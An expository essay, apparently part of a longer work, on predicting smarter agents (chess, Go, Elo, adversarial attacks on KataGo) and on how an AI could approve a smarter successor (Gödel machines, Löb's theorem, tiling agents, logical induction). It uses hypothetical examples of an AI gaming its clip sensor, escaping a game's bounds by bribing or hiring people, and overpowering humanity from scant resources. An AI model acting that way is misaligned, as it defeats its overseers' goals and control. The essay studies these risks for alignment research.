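If the paperclip factory's AI makes itself smarter, its owner will want to know what to expect from the new version. In October 2008, Yudkowsky wrote several blog posts about a simpler case of this problem, in which a weak chess player faces a strong one. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008), who estimated that he played about two games a year, considered what he could predict about a game against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He could predict that Kasparov would win, but not his exact next move. He could also predict that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight, wouldn't allow an immediate checkmate, and, less reliably, wouldn't leave his queen open to capture.

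Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, later called this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions but more confident of their outcome. The idea is consistent with one part of Vinge's "opaque wall", the claim that people can't predict a smarter agent's exact actions, but not with the claim that they can know nothing about the agent. Whether they can predict the outcome depends on how much they know about the agent's goal and its ability to reach it.

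### Why predicting every move would take equal skill

The argument that people can't predict the exact actions usually features Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. In such a domain, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose you can name Deep Blue's move in any chess position before it makes the move.
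2. You sit down to play somebody else. On each turn, you work out what Deep Blue would do in your place.
3. You make that move.
4. All your moves are now Deep Blue's moves, so you score as well as Deep Blue would against the same opponent.
5. You are therefore at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. If you aren't that good, you can't have been able to name its move in every position.

The conclusion is only that a weaker player can't predict the stronger player's move in some positions. It doesn't limit how many moves the weaker player can predict. When a player in check has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict it. A good club player might predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still lose, because the few missed moves can decide the game.

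The principle also doesn't imply that a smarter agent can predict a weaker one. Yudkowsky pointed out that to predict an opponent's exact moves, he would have to predict the opponent's errors too, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. Unpredictable behaviour is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, because a grandmaster can't tell which blunder a child will make next, and no one can predict the choice of a player who tosses a coin between two equally good moves.

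A reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all of its calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books. A person who evaluated one a second would need more than six years to match one second of its work, and over 1,100 years to match three minutes. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this because it covers only predictions made without a machine's help. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue can predict the first one's moves, but can also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue.

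The factory's owner could likewise run a copy of the improved AI in a simulated factory before giving the AI control of the real one. The test would show what the AI does in the situations the owner thought to simulate. Later proofs about undecidability address a separate question, whether any procedure could predict the behaviour of every possible program.

Outside chess, the argument applies to choices rather than physical abilities. Anyone can move a bishop, but a person who could predict a surgeon's every decision might still lack the manual skill to operate. The predictor would also need the same information as the agent. An AI that designs a successor smarter than itself has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. Arbital calls reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection.

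### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Someone who can't tell Deep Blue's good moves from its bad ones might, in a position with 20 legal moves, give each a 5% chance. This forecast is sure to be well calibrated, meaning that things given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, because exactly one of the 20 moves will be played. Calibration alone is therefore a low standard. Yudkowsky compared two people who take a quiz with ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of each answer and gets nine right, while the other is 80% sure and gets eight right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is better at telling truth from falsehood.

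Yudkowsky then imagined a computer that chose its moves at random, using the probabilities in his forecast for Kasparov. In a later version of the example, the strong player is Deep Blue and the random one is called RandomBlue. If you give each of the 20 possible moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue picks among them with equal probability. Your forecast for its next move is then the same as your forecast for Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

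A simplified position shows how both forecasts can be right. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 moves is good, that you have no idea which, and that Deep Blue always finds it. To get the chance that a player makes the good move, add up over all 20 moves the chance that the move *m* is the good one, times the chance that the player picks *m* if it is:

P(good move) = Σ P(m is good) × P(player picks m | m is good)

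The probability of making a good move is 20 × 1/20 × 1, or 100%, for Deep Blue and 20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 5%, for RandomBlue. Over ten such turns, Deep Blue is still certain to make ten good moves, while RandomBlue's chance of doing so is about one in ten trillion. You gave each individual move the same probability for both players, but only Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good.

The two forecasts for the next move match because your computing power is limited. The rules of chess determine which move is good, so with unlimited computing power you could work it out. You would then give that move a 100% chance from Deep Blue but still only 5% from RandomBlue. Yudkowsky said he was not "logically omniscient", meaning that he did not know everything that followed from what he already knew. One commenter on his post suggested treating this as an ordinary case of one side having more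 information. The arithmetic is the same if a prize is in one of 20 boxes and only the other player has looked inside.

The example also explains why an unexpected move can be bad news from one opponent and good news from another. If Kasparov made a move that Yudkowsky had thought very unlikely, Yudkowsky would groan, because Kasparov had probably seen something he had missed. A strong player chooses a move only after judging it better than the alternatives, so the choice is evidence that the move is better than it looks. Yudkowsky would be pleased if the random player made such a move, because a random choice is no evidence of that. His reaction to Kasparov's move is justified only to the extent that he has good reason to believe Kasparov judges the position better than he does.

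### What an observer has to know

People can often predict a result without predicting the steps, even when no intelligence is involved. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of one of Yudkowsky's posts, gave the example of many coin tosses, about half of which will be heads. That prediction follows from the odds on each toss. Predicting the result of Deep Blue's game takes more than your odds on each move, since those odds are the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue. You also need to know that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it.

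A thermostat is a better counterexample. Someone who sets one to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room for weeks ahead but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. The commenter who raised this saw nothing mysterious in it, since every control system chooses its actions to produce a fixed result. The commenter is right that goal-directed systems in general, including very simple ones, have predictable outcomes and unpredictable actions. Intelligence adds a further reason for the actions to be unpredictable. You could easily predict when a thermostat would switch on if you knew the weather and the number of people, but you can't predict Deep Blue's moves even when you can see the whole chessboard.

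*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists what such a prediction requires, using the example of a friend who drives you to the airport in a strange city. You can't predict a single turn, but you are confident that you will arrive. To be confident, you have to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, and that nothing will stop the car, such as a flood that closes every road. If any of these beliefs is wrong, you may miss the flight. Similarly, the factory's owner can predict a large number of paperclips only if the AI wants to make them, can plan well, knows the business and can get enough wire.

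With a friend, the goal is the easy part. With a superintelligence, it may be the hardest part to know. Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would be motivated to do, and each requires different knowledge:

- Design: If designers can give an AI a particular goal that it will pursue stably, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, perhaps even before anyone has built it. They have to know who will build the AI and what goal the builders want, and they have to be right that the builders will succeed.
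- Inheritance: An AI made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, even after later changes make it superintelligent. People have to know the motives of the original person, and the copying and the later changes must not corrupt them. Bostrom warned that corruption could easily happen.
- Convergent instrumental reasons: People may be able to predict some of an AI's instrumental goals even if they know almost nothing about its final goal. They have to know that the AI is intelligent enough to recognize what would help it, and that its situation is one in which these things would help.

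People have to know more to make a more specific prediction. The owner might predict "a great many paperclips" from the AI's design, but that prediction fails if the designers made a mistake. A prediction from convergent instrumental reasons still holds in that case but is much vaguer, perhaps only that the AI will try to get money and computing power. Bostrom thought such predictions become more useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, because it is then more likely to recognize its real instrumental reasons.

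Greater intelligence makes a prediction from design more reliable only if the goal is what people think it is. Suppose the AI's actual goal is to trigger the sensor that counts the clips. A weak AI may make clips because it can't think of another way to trigger it. A smarter one may find that waving a strip of metal in front of the sensor is faster. The owner who expected more clips from a smarter AI would then get fewer, even though the AI had become better at achieving its goal.

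### A number for the difference in skill

Yudkowsky also considered Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. He knew too little chess to make different forecasts for the two men's moves. His belief that Kasparov was better could therefore show up only in the probability he gave to each result. Chess players have a standard way to calculate an expected result, the Elo rating system, which gives each player a number based on past games. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

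E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. With a rating gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

An early version of the chess program Leela Chess Zero scored almost exactly what the formula gives for a 400-point gap. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, a grandmaster, got 4 of a possible 44 points, from one win and six draws. Leela got the other 40, or 91%. Someone who knew only the rating gap could have predicted that score without being able to predict any of the moves.

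When the gap is small, the outcome is also hard to predict. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* give the score of Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as 3.5 to 2.5. That is 58% of the points, which corresponds to a rating gap of just under 60. So Kasparov, unlike an ordinary player, could not be almost certain of losing to Deep Blue.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a player's skill against everyone. That number comes from past games, so the formula is least reliable for a new kind of opponent. An AI that runs a factory has no rating, although researchers later used differences in Elo ratings in experiments on how well weak judges can oversee stronger systems.

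### Uncontainable on the board, contained in the world

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* extends the idea from an agent's next move to everything it might do. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, so it may do something they never considered. This is usually because the agent is smarter than they are, but an agent that is less competent overall could also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

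Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. In chess, a strong program regularly finds plans that its opponent didn't imagine. The opponent could still understand such a plan afterwards, because people know all the rules of chess and can play through the moves and see that they lead to checkmate.

An agent is strongly uncontainable when it uses facts that people don't know, so that they wouldn't recognize its solution even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces of the house, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that people in this position may also be unable to put a low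 upper limit on what the agent could achieve.

A chess program can be uncontainable on the board, but it considers only legal moves, so an opponent who can't foresee any of its plans can still be sure that none of them involves bribing the referee. This safety comes from how engineers built and connected the program, and the rules of chess don't guarantee it. Arbital points out that every game and every computer is part of the physical world. A perfect tic-tac-toe player could do better than a draw if it could use its transistors as a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

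The factory's AI can place orders, pay people and write software, so its plans aren't limited to a fixed set of moves as they would be in chess. Like the chess player, the owner has difficulty foreseeing those plans. If the AI proposes a new machine, the owner may understand the design no better than the person in the 11th century would understand the air conditioner.

The owner can still check whether the machine makes clips. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Lawful Creativity*, defined a creative surprise as an idea that ranks high in your preferences but late in your search order. A fire in a horse-drawn buggy normally just burns the buggy, so it was surprising that a vehicle with an internal combustion engine had a fire inside it and moved forward. Even a strange solution has to achieve something to count as one. The person in the 11th century could feel that the room had become cooler. But this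 test works only after the machine is running, and only for the effects that somebody thinks to check. The air conditioner could cool the room and still leak something poisonous.

### Surprising moves in Go, good and bad

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its move 37 in the second game astonished expert commentators, and AlphaGo won. The move has become the standard example of a machine surprising people with its creativity. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, doubted that it was so remarkable. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from millions of games against itself, so Bailey thought it would have been stranger if it had learned only the kinds of moves people already played. Bailey also argued that the program could easily have chosen a different move.

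Both points are compatible with Vingean uncertainty. People can expect a program to make surprising moves without knowing which ones, and if several moves would have won, the winner was easier to predict than the move. Still, move 37 is weak evidence. It is one move from one match, and people remember it because AlphaGo won.

Surprise also depends on what people have studied. ChessBase's *Machine creativity* quotes the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand, who said he had to learn from computer analysis that many moves he had thought ugly were very strong and that many he had thought strong were not. People who study a program's games can come to expect moves that once shocked them, though a newer program may shock them again.

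In a stronger test, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program and the strongest publicly available at the time. Their program, the adversary, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. While planning its moves, it could use KataGo's own neural network to predict the replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

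The adversary won 95.7% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions for each move, which the researchers estimated was much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, the adversary still won 72%. It won by luring KataGo into a rare kind of blunder about whether a large ring of stones was safe, not by playing Go well. Human amateurs beat the adversary, and human experts learned to use its trick against KataGo without a computer's help.

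KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A win rate of 95.7% would put the adversary about 540 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was good evidence of how it would do against other ordinary opponents, but not against one that had trained on its weaknesses. An observer who predicted that KataGo would beat the adversary was right that it was trying to win but wrong about its competence in those positions.

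The blunders are also a reason not to trust every surprising move by a strong program. Someone who had learned from move 37 might have watched KataGo leave its stones in danger and wrongly assumed that there was a deep reason for it. A brilliant move and a blunder can look equally strange, so an observer needs some independent way to tell whether the program is in a situation that it handles well.

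*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. After KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, it won 92% of its games. Another adversary won 91% using a different trick. The researchers then ran nine rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The final version rarely lost to attackers used in its training, but a new one beat it in 81% of games. The third defence, a different type of neural network, had the same weakness.

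The defences helped somewhat. When the defended programs searched 65,536 positions for each move, the adversaries won 56% of games against a version trained on examples and 42% against the one that had been through nine rounds. The researchers also report in *Beyond the Board* that new attacks took more training to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. But the adversaries' win rates were still very high for programs that play such poor Go.

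This evidence does not refute Vinge's principle. The adversary had KataGo's network to help it predict the replies, and the human experts who copied its trick could not predict every move, only one type of mistake, which was enough to win. This offers some hope that weaker agents could find and use the flaws of a smarter one. However, the researchers had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise on and could lose thousands of games without harm. People facing a superintelligence that kept changing might have neither advantage.

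### Chess with a piece missing

Arbital claims that an AI with strongly superhuman abilities might win a conflict despite starting with far fewer resources. Its examples range from a Go program that beats the best human player after giving them a two-stone advantage to an AI that defeats all the world's armed forces after starting with a protein synthesizer and 72 hours. No experiment comes near the extreme claim, but the mild one has been tested many times in games where chess programs play strong humans at odds, which means starting without one or more pieces.

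Later versions of Leela can play with large handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that the program started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and won 14 of 18 games and drew two. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports its matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast chess players. In the games in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela started without its queen, while its opponents gave up only a knight. Those opponents included a grandmaster and several international masters, the rank below. The last column of the table uses the Elo formula to convert each score into the rating gap that would produce it in games without a handicap.

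| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's score | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 | 280 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 | 340 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 | 130 |
| Queen (opponent without a knight) | International masters and a grandmaster | Blitz | Over 86% in 300 games | Over 315 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, faster than blitz | Drawn | 0 |

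The results come from different versions of Leela, different opponents and different time limits, so small differences between the rows mean little. But they do show that superior skill can make up for a large disadvantage, and that a large enough disadvantage cancels the benefit of skill. Nakamura had expected the rook to help him more than it did. One explanation, from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), is that the usual piece values apply to the end of a game, and at the start a missing rook is only slightly worse than a missing knight. If one particular missing pawn counts as 1, a missing knight is estimated at 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8.

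Leela's success depends on human mistakes. The grandmaster Sadler explained that when a program gives odds, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means sacrificing more pawns. A perfect opponent with an extra knight would almost certainly win however Leela played. How much material skill can make up for therefore depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes, and people make more of them when they have only a few seconds to think.

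Preparation also helps the weaker side. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player describes how he beat the program with a 250-year-old opening line, which worked because Leela doesn't avoid well-known openings when it gives up a knight. As with KataGo, the human could win without matching the program's general skill by finding a situation in which it was less effective.

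People who expect a program to improve may still misjudge by how much. According to a forum post, *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, people at first expected the program to be competitive at knight odds against players rated around 2400 on Lichess, a chess website. The upgraded version was winning overwhelmingly after giving away two knights. Vingean uncertainty allows for this kind of error, since people correctly predicted that the results would improve but not how large a handicap the program could overcome.

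A conflict outside chess would differ in ways that could favour either side. An AI in the world could earn money and buy more computers, whereas Leela can't get its knight back before the game begins. The AI's human opponents might have options that Nakamura didn't, such as asking thousands of other people for help or cutting off the electricity. A chess program knows the rules completely, but an AI trying to build a new kind of machine may have to run slow experiments to find out what works. Even with an excellent plan, the factory's AI couldn't make paperclips until the wire arrived.

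## How an AI could trust a successor smarter than itself, from 2013

When the paperclip factory's AI considers a smarter replacement for itself, it faces the same difficulty as the factory's owner. By Vinge's principle, it can't predict everything the replacement will do, but it still has to decide whether to switch the replacement on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a human who builds an AI to help with the human's goals with an AI that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. Keeping the old software doesn't avoid the problem, since tomorrow's version of the AI will also make choices that today's version can't foresee.

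*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second when it has the opportunity.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest possible rule for accepting a change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 showed how a formula can refer to itself. The machine's goal is a utility such as the expected total of all its future rewards:

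u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(end) ]

In the factory, the reward *r* for each day could be the number of clips made that day. The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary program for doing its job and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, its rewards, the computing costs of its actions and whatever its designers know about the environment.
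3. The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code as it is.
4. As soon as one of these proofs succeeds, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that such a rewrite is globally optimal relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search strategy. This is because the value of leaving the code as it is includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the searcher finds a rewrite that would bring the factory's output to 1,600 clips, while the current code would make 1,000. If the unchanged machine would keep searching and find a rewrite worth 2,000 clips tomorrow, then leaving the code alone is worth about 2,000. The first rewrite is worse than that, so the machine can't prove it is better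 and keeps searching.

The machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepted this limit and argued that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof. An engineer has a good reason to install new planning software if she tries it on last year's orders and finds that it saves wire. A proof that the software will increase *u* would need axioms about wire suppliers, customers and the weather, and would be only as reliable as those axioms.

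Some rewrites are relatively easy to justify, such as a sorting routine that gives the same output in half the time. A new program that will choose its own actions by searching for proofs is much harder to justify, because the machine has to reason about conclusions that nobody has reached yet.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this harder case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

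Let *T* be the theory that the factory's AI reasons with, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. Call an action good if it serves the AI's goal. The AI takes an action only when it has proved in *T* that the action is good. Its proposed successor follows the same rule with the same theory but has far better hardware, so it will find proofs that the old AI never would. To approve the successor, the AI might argue like this:

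1. The successor takes an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is good.
2. If *T* proves that *b* is good, then *b* is good.
3. Every action the successor takes is therefore good.

The AI can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step requires more than accepting each theorem of *T* once it has a proof. The AI must accept in advance that every theorem of *T* is true, including those nobody has proved yet. It needs to prove this step inside *T*, as a statement about *T* itself.

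The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 when this is possible. Write □*p* for "*T* proves *p*". Löb's theorem applies to any such theory that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves (□p → p), then T proves p.

So *T* can prove "if *T* proves that *b* is good, then *b* is good" only for actions that it already proves to be good. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when *p* is a contradiction, "□*p* → *p*" amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent. The theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

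The proof is short. It uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *p*". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that *T* proves □*p* → *p*, and carry out the first three steps inside *T*:

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* proves what *L* is equivalent to, namely □*L* → *p*. It also proves □*L*, because it can check its own proof of *L*. From these two results it proves *p*. So □*L* → □*p*.
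2. By assumption, □*p* → *p*. So □*L* → *p*.
3. This is the very statement that *L* is equivalent to, so *T* has now proved *L*.
4. Since *T* proves *L*, it also proves □*L*. Combined with step 2, this gives a proof of *p*.

The argument needs only self-referring sentences and three modest assumptions, so it doesn't depend on paperclips or on how an AI works. The assumptions are that *T* can prove that it draws ordinary inferences from its theorems, that whenever *T* proves a sentence it can also prove that it has done so, and that *T* can prove this second fact about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions and become inconsistent when combined with self-reference. Researchers in game theory, computer science and philosophy use these logics to model agents. The paper also presents two logics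 that avoid the obstacle, but avoiding inconsistency doesn't by itself give an agent grounds to approve a successor.

### Why each successor needs a weaker theory

Despite Löb's theorem, the AI can still approve any action that it can itself prove good. If it did this for every action the successor might take, it would never need step 2, but it would have to find all the successor's proofs first and would gain nothing by building the successor. An argument for a smarter successor therefore has to take the form "for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* is good", without naming particular actions such as ordering 40 spools of wire. Logicians call "for every" a quantifier, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require that the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers. This requirement is Vinge's principle written as a rule about proofs. To meet it, the AI needs step 2 for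 all actions at once, including those it has no proof about.

Löb's theorem can even create trust when the action is specified in advance. *Math for AI safety* describes a program called FairBot, which plays a game with another program whose code it can read and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although each may seem stuck waiting for a proof about the other. Let *p* be "both cooperate". If a proof of *p* exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, so the theory proves □*p* → *p*. By Löb's theorem, it then proves *p*. FairBot only needs a proof about one action, cooperation, while the factory's AI has to approve actions that it can't list.

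An AI can prove step 2 about a theory weaker than its own. Start with a theory T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves about good actions is true. Let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The AI that uses T₀ can't approve any successor that reasons in the same way. A thousand rewrites would use up a thousand levels. An infinite stack of levels doesn't help, because an AI that accepts all of them still has to give its successor a particular one, such as level one million, which allows only a million more rewrites.

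Each successor may have better hardware and faster search than its predecessor, but it must accept fewer axioms. The difficulty also applies to an AI that doesn't change, since it will still have to act on proofs tomorrow. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent that does modify itself can't even affirm that its reasoning before the modification was sound.

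Real computers can search only for proofs up to some length, but this limit doesn't by itself remove the obstacle. The logician Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates under weaker assumptions. The same kind of self-reference works once the permitted length is large enough.

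### Ways round the obstacle with proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two constructions in which an infinite series of agents can each justify the next without falling below a chosen level of reasoning power. In one, each agent seeks a guarantee that holds for an unspecified number of steps, κ, instead of forever, and needs its successor's reasoning to be correct for only κ − 1 steps. Because κ is never given a fixed value, all the agents can use the same theory. The construction suits a goal such as "never exceed the budget", which an observer can check one step at a time. However, a guarantee for κ steps is weaker than one for all time, and the agents cannot prove that κ is as large as they need.

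The other danger is too much trust, which Yudkowsky illustrated with what he called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI's goal is for somebody to press a button, on any day. If the AI fully trusts its later versions, it can reason that tomorrow's version will act only in ways that guarantee a press, so it need not press the button today. Every later version can reason the same way. Each then has what looks like a proof that the button will be pressed, but nobody ever presses it. A satisfactory theory has to let an AI leave a task to its successors while ensuring that one of them eventually does it.

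*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes to let the new agent think but not act. The original agent then only has to accept the new agent's judgement about a particular action, which is a more tractable problem than giving it general permission to act. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The factory's AI might build a brilliant planner but have its old software approve each order. This could slow the planner down, and somebody would need to ensure that the planner couldn't gain control by another route. A commenter on the forum post *seeking collaborators* similarly suggested that researchers could accept a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, provided that everything below it can become very capable.

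### Why expected utility didn't settle the matter

Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, argued that expected utility, the usual model of an agent, doesn't satisfy Vinge's principle. To value the purchase of a new planning system, such an agent works out what the system would do after every possible series of events. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations a day, there are 10²⁰ possible series over ten days. An agent that can go through all of them has nothing to gain from a better planner. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on proofs because they thought proofs were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, though they considered it unlikely that real systems would rely on proofs alone.

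Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An AI can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without claiming to have proved them. But it still needs consistent beliefs about its own beliefs, and the sentence *G*, "the AI gives *G* a probability below 50%", makes that difficult. If the AI knows it gives *G* 30%, it also knows that *G* is true and should give it 100%. If it knows it gives *G* 70%, it also knows that *G* is false and should give it 0%.

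Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed in 2013 that a system of probabilities can almost escape this. Their reflection principle states that if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P(φ) < b ) = 1

The system gives *G* exactly 50%. It is certain that this value lies between 49% and 51%, and between any closer limits around 50%, but not which side of 50% it is on. This very slight uncertainty about its own beliefs keeps the system consistent. Demski and colleagues note that the system isn't computationally feasible. The principle also concerns what the system knows about its present beliefs, not whether it has reason to rely on its later ones.

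### Self-trust in logical inductors

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues came closer to such a reason in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. Ordinary Dutch book arguments assume that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. As Demski and colleagues explain, this assumption becomes unclear when some conclusions are merely hard to compute, so a logical inductor only has to resist bets that are easy to find.

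One consequence is a self-trust theorem. Suppose the inductor estimates the probability of a hard statement today, conditional on its own more refined estimate next year being above 80%. Today's estimate will be about 80% or higher. The inductor can do this without working out what next year's estimate will be or how it will reach it, so the result fits Vinge's principle much better than a calculation of every future step would.

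The condition needs a slightly blurred threshold, because sentences like *G* would otherwise cause trouble again. If the inductor's probability for *G* is below 50%, then *G* is certainly true, so the inductor shouldn't defer to that low probability.

The theorem covers only part of what the factory's AI needs. It describes the inductor's behavior in the limit, after a great deal of computation, but not how reliable the inductor will be by any particular date. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The theorem relates the inductor to later states of the same algorithm, whereas the AI may want to hand the factory to a system of a different design. Finally, the theorem is about beliefs, and a successor with excellent beliefs about paperclips might still use them to make staples.

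### Tiling theorems for agents that maximize utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried in 2025 to include actions again. They used updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before seeing its present situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it gives you $100 only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Under ordinary decision theories, you should keep your $10 once you have seen heads. Before the toss, an agent that follows one of these theories therefore doesn't trust its later self to pay, and would like to rewrite itself. An updateless agent pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

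The simplest theorem in the paper covers an agent that uses a single calculation to choose its policy, meaning its response to every possible observation. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only behaviour affects the result, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out everything it will ever do.

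In their strongest theorem, the agent chooses one response at a time and knows only that its later choices will come from the same decision rule. It still never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the proof needs several assumptions. One is that each modification changes only one response to one observation. Another is that the agent expects its later choice to be worth as much as the best option, and estimates that value as accurately as if it knew which option was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Yudkowsky was confident that Kasparov would win, but he couldn't have put an exact value on each of Kasparov's moves, which is similar to what the theorem requires of the agent.

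The theorem also can't give the factory's AI a reason to accept a particular change that would make it smarter, because it proves that an agent of this kind has no reason to change itself at all. In *coherent care*, Demski discusses another difficulty, which is that updateless decision theory needs a prior, a set of probabilities from before any evidence, and it isn't clear which mathematical truths a real agent's prior should already include.

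*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the most demanding assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice can be wrong by up to ε, its preference for a self-modification is at most ε, so the error doesn't grow through the proof. With repeated learning, the average error tends to zero. The argument guarantees the best result only if the probabilities of the agent's different choices are independent or the agent keeps exploring its environment.

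An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it keeps making large mistakes, say on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on. That may be acceptable for wire orders, but it is less acceptable for a rewrite that the AI can't undo. Exploration is also a poor way to learn about such rewrites. Demski and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never reaches a time at which it has seen all the consequences.

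### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin (2026) takes a more practical approach in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. A proposer, which might be a language model, suggests a change to a system and supplies evidence for it. A small, trusted program called the gate checks the evidence, and the system changes only if the gate accepts it. Nobody has to trust the proposer, because checking a proof is mechanical and usually far easier than finding one.

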